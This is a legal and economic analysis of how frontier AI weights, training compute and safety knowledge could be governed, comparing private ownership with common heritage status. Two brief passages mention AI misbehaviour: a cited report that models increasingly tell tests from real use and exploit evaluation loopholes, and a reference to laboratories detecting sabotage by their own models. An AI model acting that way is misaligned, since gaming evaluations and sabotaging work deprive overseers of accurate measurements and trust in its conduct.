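# Legal categories for governing frontier AI as a global public interest

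## What is being governed, and what a legal category decides

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies in a few states build these models, while governments, scholars and some of the companies say that the results concern everyone. International law already has categories for such matters. States have declared the deep seabed the common heritage of humankind and climate change a common concern of humankind, and they have put civilian nuclear material under inspection. Common heritage rules out ownership of the resource. Common concern leaves ownership unchanged but makes the problem a matter for all states. Inspection also leaves ownership unchanged, but outsiders check what the owner does. Anyone applying one of these categories to frontier AI must first say which part it should govern, because the term "frontier AI" covers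 at least a file, a stock of machines and a body of knowledge.

### The three assets

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has the file containing them and enough computing power can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines how the US government would cope with a theft of weights, quotes security researchers who say that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what the training cost. The thief would still need chips to run it on and people who know how to set it up. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, therefore slightly overstates the case when it treats access to the weights as functionally the same as having trained the model, minus the hundreds of millions of dollars.

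The developers hold the weights, and many guard them more closely than the science behind them. *Position* (2026), a paper on intellectual property in joint research between universities and firms, points out that OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper and Google published the architecture of its PaLM model in full, and that neither company released the trained weights. (Some developers do publish theirs. These are the open-weight models.)

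Training compute means the chips, data centres and power that a developer uses to train a model. The phrase can also mean the number of arithmetic operations those machines perform. That number is useful for deciding which models a rule covers, but nobody can own or allocate it, so questions of ownership concern the machines. The companies that own the machines are often not the ones that use them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research institute that tracks the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips (a standard Nvidia processor),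 with a 90% range from roughly 1.25 to 2.2 million, probably more than any other frontier developer used. A treaty that covered only "the laboratories" would therefore miss the owners of much of the hardware. The leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's supply, by another Epoch AI estimate, so a treaty that covered only the owners would include a lot of computing that frontier laboratories never use.

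Safety knowledge is harder to identify. It consists of the tests, methods, incident reports and research results that help make AI systems safe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes safety research as including work to understand and evaluate dangerous capabilities, training methods that reduce risky behaviour, and procedures for releasing different kinds of system safely. Companies, government institutes and universities all hold some of this knowledge, but some of the research requires access to models, which developers control. The paper outlines an international AI Safety Project that would pool researchers and computing power, and lists access to models among the things the project might fail to get.

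### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less of it, or less value in it, for others. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A good can have both properties, only one, or neither, so there are four types.

| Type of good | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Textbook example | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
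| Private good | Yes | Yes | A loaf of bread | Training compute |
| Common-pool resource | Yes | No | Fish in the open sea | None of the three assets |
| Club good | No | Yes | A subscription television channel | Secret weights; unpublished safety research |
| Public good | No | No | A lighthouse | Published weights; published safety research |

The type of good matters for law because each type leads to a different dispute. If a good is private, giving some to one party leaves less for another, so a rule has to determine who goes without. Fishing states argue over catch limits. With a club good, the dispute is over who is admitted, since one more member takes nothing from the others. With a public good, it is over who pays, since people who pay nothing still benefit.

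Compute is a private good. A chip training one model cannot train another at the same time. Uses compete for compute even within a single company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving its users, who now number around a billion. Giving other countries a share of compute therefore requires someone to give up or pay for machines and electricity.

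Model weights, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost, and copying leaves the original intact. Developers can exclude others only because they keep the file secret and sell the model's answers instead of copies of it. This arrangement is fragile. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, observes that a competitor with a stolen copy could adapt the model and sell access to it at negligible marginal cost. A developer can also turn this club good into a public good by publishing the weights, but nobody can then recall the copies. Even after publication, the data, compute and documentation behind a nominally open model can stay closed, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

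Safety knowledge is mostly non-rivalrous. If a laboratory in Seoul learns from one in Toronto how to catch a certain kind of failure, the Toronto laboratory knows no less than before. It may well be better off, because an accident in Seoul could affect Canada.

There are exceptions. Some tests become less useful once their questions circulate, because the questions can end up in training data and a good score then no longer means much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Evaluators therefore have some reason to keep good tests private. Other safety knowledge raises capability. A training method that makes a model more reliable makes it safer, but also makes it a better product and a better weapon component. A serious test of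 whether a model can help someone build a pathogen has to include a fair amount of information about how to build one.

### Why a lead is rivalrous when the file is not

*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) classifies language models in this scheme as quasi-public goods. It argues that they are non-rivalrous, because one model can serve millions of people at once at a marginal cost near zero, but excludable, because the developer can restrict access. The paper's index is meant to measure where models fall in the scheme, and is the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for non-rivalry, non-excludability and net effects on outsiders.

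Their theoretical score for non-rivalry is

$$C_q = \frac{q^*}{q^* + Q}$$

where $Q$ is the number of users and $q^*$ is the level of use at which congestion sets in. With few users the score is close to 1, and when use reaches the congestion point it is one half. In their history of OpenAI's models, which uses indicators of user load and capacity, the score falls from 0.95 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.70 for GPT-3 and 0.45 for GPT-4 in 2023. The whole index falls from 0.86 to 0.37, with the sharpest drop in non-excludability.

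By this measure, a model stops being non-rivalrous when its service gets crowded. But the congestion that Zhang and Zhang measure is in compute. When too many people query GPT-4, chips run short, and running a second copy of the weights in another data centre shortens the queue. The weights themselves remain non-rivalrous. The scores for open-weight models show the same confusion. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gets the lowest non-rivalry score of the five compared (0.30), largely because Zhang and Zhang count its 40 million downloads as load, even though one person's download doesn't prevent anyone else from using the model.

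Non-rivalry also fails in a second way, for which the index has no term. Much of a frontier model's value to its holder depends on others lacking one as good. *CloakLM* states that a provider loses its commercial advantage entirely once a competitor has the weights. For states, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that adversaries who steal weights could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage. In both cases the victim still has the weights but loses its lead. Economists call a good positional when its value depends on how much of it others have, and a positional good is rivalrous under the definition above, which covers value as well as quantity.

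How much one holder of a model loses when others have the same weights depends on the use. Two hospitals that read scans with the same model do not interfere with each other. Two intelligence services that use it to search each other's software for flaws do, because a flaw one service finds is valuable only until the other's copy finds it too and the other repairs it. The textbook answer that sharing weights leaves the holder no worse off is therefore about right for the hospitals and badly wrong for the intelligence services.

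A developer's lead also shrinks with time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Those estimates date from 2023 or earlier, and the rate may have changed. If they are still roughly right, the developer of a two-year-old model has little advantage left to lose by sharing the model, and the remaining case for secrecy rests mainly on the danger of misuse. Positional value is highest for the newest models. Ho and colleagues expected the geopolitical benefits of AI to make states reluctant to regulate their own developers, and states would probably be even more reluctant to give the newest weights away.

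### How international law reaches a company

The statute of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, lists three sources of international law for its judges to apply: treaties, custom ("a general practice accepted as law") and general principles that national legal systems recognise. The judges use earlier judgments and the writings of scholars only to help establish what the rules are.

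The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A treaty binds the states that have consented to it and generally creates no obligations for other states.

Customary international law can bind a state that has signed no treaty. It forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* explain that customary rules bind all states except persistent objectors, which are states that clearly objected while the rule was still forming and have kept objecting since. A customary rule made specially for frontier models would take years of practice to form, so a state that hosts the main laboratories would have plenty of time to object. Older customary duties, such as a state's duty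 to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not harm other states, can apply without a special rule.

Soft law consists of declarations, resolutions and guidelines that are not legally binding. The standard example for AI is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after a summit in England in 2023. It recognised that frontier AI poses particular safety risks, and the summit led to the series of scientific reports that Bengio chairs. Companies have made similar commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but find that most risk management is still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to make some practices legal requirements. States can make a declaration binding by writing it into a treaty, or by following it for long enough out of a sense of legal obligation.

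Treaties and customary international law apply mainly to states. OpenAI cannot become a party to a treaty, as the United Nations convention defines the term, and only states may be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice. A treaty applies to a company through national law.

Suppose several states agree to admit inspectors to every data centre above a certain size. Each state would then usually need a statute that requires operators to admit the inspectors and lets an agency fine those that refuse, though in some countries the courts can apply certain treaty provisions directly. If a parliament never passes the statute, an operator may be able to turn the inspectors away lawfully, even though its government is then in breach of its obligations to the other parties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its national law to justify the breach.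 A treaty also normally covers a state's entire territory, so the government could not quietly leave out the province where the data centres are.

By the time any AI treaty takes effect, companies will have trained many powerful models. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a treaty does not apply to acts completed before it took effect, and a finished training run is such an act. But holding a model's weights is, on an ordinary reading, a continuing situation, so the treaty could cover it from the day it takes effect.

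Governments can also regulate companies through parallel national laws, without a treaty. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have done this with export controls that stop the sale of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

### Four questions for every category

"Global public interest" is a goal that gives governments a reason to make rules but does not determine which rules a judge or an official must apply. Two governments can agree that frontier AI should serve everyone, yet one may want a treaty that puts model weights under joint management while the other wants strong private ownership and cheap subscriptions. A legal status has consequences that do not depend on anyone's view of the goal. For example, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the deep seabed the status of common heritage, so its parties may not recognise a state's claim to own any part of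 it.

Four questions bring out the consequences of any such status:

1. Who holds title to the asset?
2. Who may use it, and with whose permission?
3. What duties follow, and for whom?
4. Who receives a share of the asset, of access to it or of the proceeds?

Who owns an asset, who may use it, who has duties concerning it and who receives the proceeds are separate questions. When OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Microsoft keeps title and OpenAI has the use, both have duties under the contract and under national law, and the proceeds go to the two companies and their investors. A government could change any one of these arrangements and leave the rest alone. A compulsory safety test adds a duty without taking anyone's property. A rule that reserves some of a data centre's hours for foreign researchers changes who may use the chips, and a levy on revenue changes only who gets the money. The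 effect of a rule can also depend on the asset. A requirement to hand over chips takes more from a company than a requirement to hand over incident reports, because the company can keep copies of the reports.

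## Frontier AI as private property under national law

By default, frontier AI belongs to companies. A developer that trains a model holds it under the ordinary contract, company and intellectual property law of the countries where it operates, and needs no approval from any international body. A treaty that gave frontier AI any other status would have to override some of that law.

One argument for leaving the law alone is that investors pay for chips and training runs because they expect the company to keep the resulting model and sell its services. If a treaty could take a finished model away, they would invest less in the next one, and governments would have to make up the difference or accept slower progress. Some people would welcome slower progress, but that is a separate question from ownership. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model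 for AGI*, expects frontier companies to need hundreds of billions of dollars or more in capital. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Bostrom also argues that property rules which courts have applied for generations may hold up better under pressure than a new organisation that governments create for the purpose.

Governments still have some power over privately owned AI. Bostrom compares AI companies to arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing. The US government typically owns no stake in these arms makers, but it is their main customer, posts staff in their plants, restricts what they may share with foreigners and can compel them to fill its orders first. In Europe, the AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

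Markets also spread some of the benefits, since people can use OpenAI's services without owning any part of the company. Bostrom notes that when several developers compete, lower prices give customers a good part of what a monopolist would have kept as profit. But customers have no claim on the model itself, so the developer can raise the price or leave the country.

### What a developer owns when it owns the weights

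The word "property" fits chips better than weights. A company owns processors much as it owns lorries, but weights are information. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, matches code with copyright, eligible methods with patents, and weights with trade secrets.

The international minimum for trade secrets comes from the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS), which binds the members of the World Trade Organization. Under Article 39, people and companies must be able to stop others from disclosing, acquiring or using information in their lawful control, without their consent, "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information has to meet three conditions:

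- it is secret, in that people who normally deal with such information do not know it and cannot readily get it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Closed weights easily meet all three requirements for a trade secret. An engineer who sells a copy breaches a duty of confidence, and a rival who buys it is also liable if it knew the copy was obtained unlawfully or was grossly negligent in not knowing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that patents and copyrights need an inventor or an author, while a trade secret needs only someone with a legal right to possess the information, however it was produced. Trade secrecy therefore suits weights, which come from an automated process.

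Trade secret protection is narrower than ownership of a thing, though. It gives no remedy against a competitor that independently trains an equally good model, and EU legislation expressly does not treat trade secrets as exclusive rights. It also ends when the information stops being secret. When copies of Meta's Llama model spread online in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to the sites hosting them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests.

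Copyright would serve developers better, since it lasts for decades and survives publication, but Henderson and Lemley think weights probably do not qualify for it in the United States. The US Copyright Office requires a human author who exercised creative control over the work and "actually formed" its expressive elements, whereas training sets billions of values that no engineer chooses individually. Even if a court accepted the engineers as authors, weights are functional, and copyright does not protect function. Article 9.2 of TRIPS likewise extends copyright to expressions but not to "mathematical concepts as such".

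No court decision settles whether a developer can hold copyright in model weights. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal of Stephen Thaler, who sought copyright in a picture his AI system had made without a human author. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Court can still take up the human-authorship rule in a later case. Thaler's case also concerned an AI system's output rather than its weights, and he claimed no direct human contribution to the picture. A developer could point to its engineers' choices of data and training method, though *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether such choices make someone the author of the weights. The same paper also raises the possibility that, if weights are a compressed form of the training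 data, they contain copies or adaptations of other people's work. Novelists and newspapers would then have a copyright claim over the weights even if the developer had none.

European law also gives a fifteen-year right to those who invest substantially in a database. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on the publisher's legal blog, argues that weights could qualify. However, the EU's Court of Justice counts money spent on collecting existing material but not money spent on creating it. The post responds that training organises information already present in the data, which seems unconvincing because nobody could have looked up the weights beforehand. Only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so it would help a French developer more than a Californian one.

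### Can a state force a developer to disclose?

TRIPS leaves governments more room to compel disclosure of trade secrets than is often assumed. 't Hoen (2025), a lawyer who works on access to medicines, argues that Article 39 forbids only dishonest commercial conduct, so it does not stop a government from compelling a company to share manufacturing know-how. On that reading, a parliament could order a developer to show its weights to a regulator without breaching TRIPS. An order to give them to a competitor is harder to defend, because it would destroy the secrecy the article protects. European judges have already refused to treat secrecy as a complete defence against a milder form of disclosure. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection, Model Extraction* notes that, under EU data protection law, people can obtain meaningful information about the logic of an automated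 system even where the company invokes trade secrets.

Some trade agreements also restrict government demands for source code, the instructions that programmers write. The CPTPP is a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom but not the United States. Under Article 14.17, a member government may not require access to the source code of software owned by a person of another member as a condition for importing, selling or using that software. The ban covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure. A regulator may still order changes to the code to make it comply with the law, but the article has no express exception for a regulator that wants to read the code. That regulator would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for protecting human life or health.

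Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, is wider in that it also protects algorithms expressed in source code, but narrower in that it lets regulators and courts obtain both the code and the algorithms for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. Canada could therefore demand the code of a particular American model if it suspected a specific fault. But if it required every developer to deposit code before release, an American company could object that a standing requirement is not a specific inspection.

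Weights probably fall outside both articles. Nobody writes them in a programming language, which makes it hard to call them source code and is also the first obstacle to copyright that the Wolters Kluwer post lists. A developer might answer that the articles would be pointless if they protected the short program that runs a model but not the file that determines what the model does. That argument is reasonable, but treaty interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words. Both articles protect only foreign owners, so neither restrains a developer's home state.

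Investment treaties mostly require states to pay compensation for a taking instead of prohibiting it. A typical treaty lets a state expropriate a foreign investor's property if it acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and pays compensation, usually at market value. Many treaties count intellectual property as an investment and let the investor bring its claim before international arbitrators. The amount at stake would depend heavily on who receives the weights. If a government published them, the developer would lose its lead and claim the lost value, whereas inspection by a regulator under secure conditions would leave that lead intact.

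Such claims can fail. Philip Morris sued Uruguay over strict cigarette packaging rules that limited the use of its trademarks, and in 2016 the arbitrators dismissed all its claims, treating the rules as a valid exercise of the state's power to protect public health. A state that adopted a genuine safety rule for AI would have a similar defence. The investor must also have an investment in the country it sues, and a company that keeps its weights in Virginia and sells subscriptions to customers in Peru may not have one in Peru.

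A company must rely on national law for protection against its own government. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides. Disclosing the data could be a taking if the statute guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted them, but not if the statute allowed the agency to disclose or use them, because Monsanto had then submitted them knowing the terms. Congress could therefore probably make disclosure a condition of future licences for frontier AI, but it would be harder to require disclosure of models that companies had already trained under a promise of secrecy.

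### Why a patent licence would not deliver the weights

People who want to open up a protected technology often propose compulsory licensing, which lets a government authorise others to use a patented invention without the owner's consent. Article 31 of TRIPS permits this, but the user must normally have tried to negotiate first (a government can waive this in an emergency), the owner must receive adequate payment, and the licensee must produce mainly for the domestic market. Article 31bis relaxes the last condition for medicines exported to countries unable to make their own.

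The COVID-19 pandemic showed that such a licence does not make a company share its know-how. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend several kinds of intellectual property for the duration of the pandemic, including the protection of undisclosed information. The decision that ministers adopted in June 2022 was much narrower. For five years, it lets developing countries authorise the use of patents needed to make COVID-19 vaccines and export what they produce more freely. It also clarifies that the TRIPS rule on confidential test data does not prevent a government from approving those vaccines quickly, but it does not oblige any company to explain how it makes a vaccine.

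That omission mattered in practice. Moderna had promised in 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, so Afrigen, a South African company, had little reason to fear a patent suit. But Moderna did not share its know-how, so Afrigen's scientists had to reconstruct a vaccine from public information. They produced their first laboratory batches in early 2022. Governments could have used the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement to fill this gap. 't Hoen reports that negotiators accepted the need for national rules on undisclosed know-how but refused a meaningful provision for sharing it across borders.

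The gap is wider for AI. Google holds a US patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, and a compulsory licence would let a firm build transformers without infringing it. The firm would still not have Google's weights. To produce equivalent weights, it would have to assemble the data and pay for a training run, the expense that made the originals valuable.

A government that wants the weights therefore needs a different legal instrument, an order to hand over the file. In one respect, this is easier to enforce than an order requiring a vaccine maker to teach others its process, because vaccine production depends on the habits of experienced staff, whereas a technician with access to the company's systems can copy weights in an afternoon. But the order works only where the state has power over the company or over a copy of the file, and most states have power over neither.

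### Data centres and territorial sovereignty

Location settles most legal questions about compute. A state can license, tax and inspect the data centres on its territory, refuse them electricity and, if it pays compensation, expropriate them. Other states cannot enforce their own laws there without its consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927. Under it, Brazil cannot send inspectors to a data centre in Texas, even if it believes the training run there concerns Brazilians.

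When a company stores a model's weights in another country, both governments have some power over the same copy. If an American company runs a data centre in the Gulf, the local government controls the building and the power supply and can seize the machines, though the files on them may be encrypted. American courts can order the company to produce files that it controls abroad, but the United States cannot lawfully send police to the site.

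### Bostrom's open global investment model

If companies keep the assets, foreigners might still share in the gains by owning shares in them. Bostrom proposes a model in which one or more corporations develop AGI under the regulation of a host government, people and states around the world buy their shares, and the host promises not to nationalise the companies, single them out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. He regards the situation in 2025 as already a rough approximation of this model, since anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Alphabet, Meta or the main chip companies.

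In the fullest version of Bostrom's proposal, a single American company would dominate, and even rival powers could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Share classes would carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like both votes and profits to spread widely, but votes could be far more concentrated than profits under such a structure. If 99% of shares carry one vote each and the other 1% carry 1,000 each, the holders of that 1% have 91% of the votes.

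Foreign investors would want some assurance that the US government will keep its promises. Bostrom suggests placing data centres and copies of the weights abroad, and possibly adding a cryptographic safeguard in which several countries send regular signed messages and the American data centres run only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a threshold of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the data centres. Under current US law, by contrast, a federal committee can block foreign purchases of sensitive companies or limit the investors' votes. The proposal also requires the host to keep the power to halt a dangerous model but give up the power to expropriate. These requirements are in tension because a two-year halt could cost shareholders as much as a confiscation.

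The obvious objection is that people without capital get nothing. Bostrom concedes that populations in poorer countries would have very little influence per person, and asks what the realistic alternative would give them. If the United States nationalised AGI, he argues, 95.8% of humanity would be shut out. He compares the two outcomes by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one person holds everything. If a fraction $p$ of the world's people hold equal shares and the rest hold none, then

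$$G = 1 - p = 1 - 0.042 \approx 0.96.$$

He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership, which would make investment somewhat less unequal than nationalisation. The difference is small, and it depends on AI shares being spread as widely as shares in general. A farmer in Malawi with no savings would hold nothing in either case.

Bostrom's better reply is that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares on behalf of the poor, and that taxes on dividends would pay for public services in many countries. But most of the governments with the largest investment funds are not those of poor countries, and the company would pay its own taxes mainly to its host country. A share's price also already includes the profits that investors expect, so a buyer gains only if the company does better than that. Open investment lets a country with money insure itself against being left behind,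 but someone else has to pay for countries without it. That money could come from aid or from a promise like the Windfall Clause, under which developers would commit in advance to give away part of any extreme profits.

### Self-regulation and the White House accord

Private ownership also leaves safety largely to the owner where the law sets no requirements. A clear recent example is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Each company commits to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent board members oversee all of this.

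The accord has no enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, did not sign it, although Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive as attending the meeting.

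CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies followed up in December, agreeing to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Existing law may also give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies, and it would have an easy case against a company that advertised controls it did not operate.

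Outsiders have little means of checking, because the auditors report to the company's own board and a separate scheme for government review of new models is confidential. The scheme is based on a June 2026 executive order that asks developers for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September, a group of advocates urged the president to publish the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Published accounts don't describe a role for foreign governments in either scheme.

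### What private ownership requires for each asset

| Asset | Who holds title? | Who may use it? | What duties follow? | Who receives a share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, mainly through trade secrecy | The developer and those it admits | Others must not obtain the file dishonestly; the developer must obey the states where it operates | Shareholders, tax authorities and paying customers |
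| Training compute | The owner of the chips and buildings | The owner and its tenants | The owner must obey the state where the machines stand | Owners, tenants and the host state |
| Safety knowledge | The holder while it is secret; nobody once it is published, apart from copyright in the text | The holder while it is secret; anyone once it is published, subject to any patents | The holder must make whatever reports national law demands | Whoever the holder chooses to tell |

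Private ownership fits safety knowledge worst. Private ownership of weights and compute at least produces sales and tax revenue, some of which reach people abroad. But a laboratory that finds an inexpensive way to detect sabotage by its own models may lawfully keep it secret, even if every competitor needs it. National law can require some disclosure. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but a laboratory in another country has no right to read those reports.

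## Frontier AI as the common heritage of humankind

Under private ownership, a country that hosts no frontier developer gets only what it can buy, tax or bargain for. Common heritage status would give every country a claim from the start. Nobody may appropriate a resource with this status, an international body manages it, and everyone shares in the benefits. The main legal sources for the principle are the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the Moon Agreement.

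### The treaty texts

In a speech to a committee of the United Nations General Assembly on 1 November 1967, Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, argued for treating the deep seabed as the common heritage of humankind. He described the metals on the ocean floor, warned of a military race there, and argued that the existing rules on acquiring territory would not protect newly independent states. He wanted income from seabed mining to go to poor countries. The general idea was older, as Mirasola (2024) points out in *Common Heritage as Public Trust*. The US president, Lyndon Johnson, had said in 1966 that the ocean floor should remain "the legacy of all human beings", but Pardo tied the idea to decolonisation.

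The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned the idea into treaty law in 1982. Part XI governs "the Area", the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction. Article 136 declares the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind (many lawyers now write "humankind"). Article 137 bars every state, company and person from appropriating any part of them. It gives all rights in the resources to mankind as a whole and has a new organisation, the International Seabed Authority, act on its behalf. Article 140 requires mining to benefit all of mankind, with particular regard for developing states. Article 144 requires the Authority to acquire mining technology and encourage its transfer to developing states, though in 1994 governments dropped the rules that forced companies to transfer their own.

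Völkerrechtsblog's *A New Liability Frontier?* (2025), a post by two scholars of the law of the sea, identifies six elements of the common heritage principle: no appropriation, rights vested in humankind, peaceful use, environmental protection, shared benefits and common management.

The ban on appropriation covers minerals only while they lie on the seabed. A company that recovers them under a contract with the Authority owns them and may sell them. Model weights are non-rivalrous, so appropriating them can only mean excluding others. A treaty that copied the ban literally would end trade secrecy in weights, but it would not make them free to download, although some people use "common heritage" as a synonym for open release. The rights would belong to humankind, and an authority would decide on humankind's behalf who gets a copy, much as nobody may mine the Area without a contract.

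A peaceful-use requirement would probably cause more trouble for AI than it has for the seabed. Article 141 reserves the Area exclusively for peaceful purposes. Some governments, including that of the United States, read such phrases as banning aggression but allowing ordinary military activity. A defence ministry could then still use a frontier model for logistics or air defence, but under a stricter reading it would have to stop, and developers would lose a large customer.

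Environmental protection could apply literally to the emissions and water use of data centres, but an AI treaty would more likely extend it to the harm that models themselves can do. Völkerrechtsblog describes protection of the seabed environment as a duty of due diligence, which requires states and contractors to take the measures that are reasonable given current science and technology.

The shared benefits could be money, access to models or computing time. Common management requires an institution to distribute them. The Seabed Authority has an Assembly of all its members and a smaller Council, and it writes the mining rules and approves contracts. An AI authority with similar powers would have to approve training runs or access to finished models.

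Scholars do not all agree on these six elements. Mirasola thinks the treaties and their history support only three commitments: nobody may claim sovereignty over the territory, its use must be peaceful, and its exploitation should benefit humanity at least minimally. Declaring AI a common heritage without further rules would therefore settle rather little.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 shows the difficulty of declaring common heritage status before agreeing on the rules. Article 11 gives the Moon and its natural resources that status and bars states, organisations and individuals from owning resources in place. It leaves the rules on mining to a future international regime, which the parties promise to establish when mining "is about to become feasible". That regime must pursue the orderly development of the resources and an equitable sharing of the benefits. Industrialised states worried about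 unclear property rights, compulsory technology transfer and a bureaucracy they could not control. Mirasola counts eighteen ratifications, none from a state with a significant space programme of its own. An AI treaty that left the rules for later would give the host states the same reasons to stay out.

### Site-banking for a training cluster

Part XI was far more specific about how to share. The Authority was to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, which would need good sites but had no means of finding them. Annex III of the Convention therefore makes commercial applicants find them:

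1. The applicant surveys an area large and valuable enough for two mining operations.
2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gives the Authority all its data on both.
3. The Authority chooses one part, normally within 45 days.
4. When the applicant gets its contract for the other part, the Authority reserves the chosen part for the Enterprise or for developing states.

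This is the familiar method of letting one child cut the cake and the other choose. Suppose the whole area is worth $T$ and the applicant divides it into parts worth $a$ and $T-a$. If the Authority takes the better part, the applicant keeps

$$\min(a,\;T-a),$$

which is largest when $a = T/2$. An even split is therefore in the applicant's own interest, as long as the Authority can tell which part is better. That is why the applicant must hand over its data.

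The rule adds little to a miner's costs when surveys are cheap compared with mines. If surveying one site costs $s$ and building the mine costs $m$, the miner pays $2s+m$ instead of $s+m$, a fractional increase of $s/(s+m)$. The miner also gives up the chance to exploit the second site, but it never owned that site.

Suppose a developer wants to build a training cluster of 100,000 chips, where a site with buildings and a power connection costs \$1 billion and the machines cost \$4 billion (both figures are invented). The closest equivalent of site-banking would require the developer to prepare two sites of equal quality and let an international authority choose one. The developer would pay \$6 billion instead of \$5 billion, or 20% more. The authority would receive an empty building with a power connection and would still need \$4 billion for machines. The Enterprise has had much the same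 problem with its sites. According to Mirasola, the 1994 changes took away the contributions states had owed it and left it in an "interim" status with no end date.

A more generous version would require two complete clusters. The developer would then pay \$10 billion for the use of one, which doubles its costs. Alternatively, it could build a single cluster and give up half the hours. In general, if an authority reserves a share $r$ of the hours, the developer's cost for each hour it keeps rises by a factor of

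$$\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

Reserving half doubles the cost, while reserving 5% raises it by a little over 5%. A developer might tolerate the smaller share as a kind of tax, but would probably move or not build to avoid the larger one.

A reserved cluster differs from a reserved seabed site in two other ways. Metal nodules will still be there if the Enterprise needs another decade to raise money, but chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a reserved cluster is worth having only if users are ready for it. Also, no state has territorial control of the deep seabed, whereas the United States could cut off foreign users of a reserved cluster in Texas unless it had agreed not to, and perhaps even if it had.

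### What the category would require for each asset

| Asset | Who holds title? | Who may use it? | What duties follow? | Who receives a share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Humankind, through an international authority | Those to whom the authority grants a licence | Holders must use the weights peacefully, keep them secure and guard against harm | All states, with particular regard for developing ones |
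| Training compute | The builder, except for any machines it must transfer | The builder, and the authority's users for the reserved part | The builder must reserve sites, machines or hours | States that receive the reserved capacity |
| Safety knowledge | Nobody, or the authority as custodian of dangerous material | Everyone, apart from dangerous material | Developers must report their findings, and the authority must pass them on | All states and laboratories |

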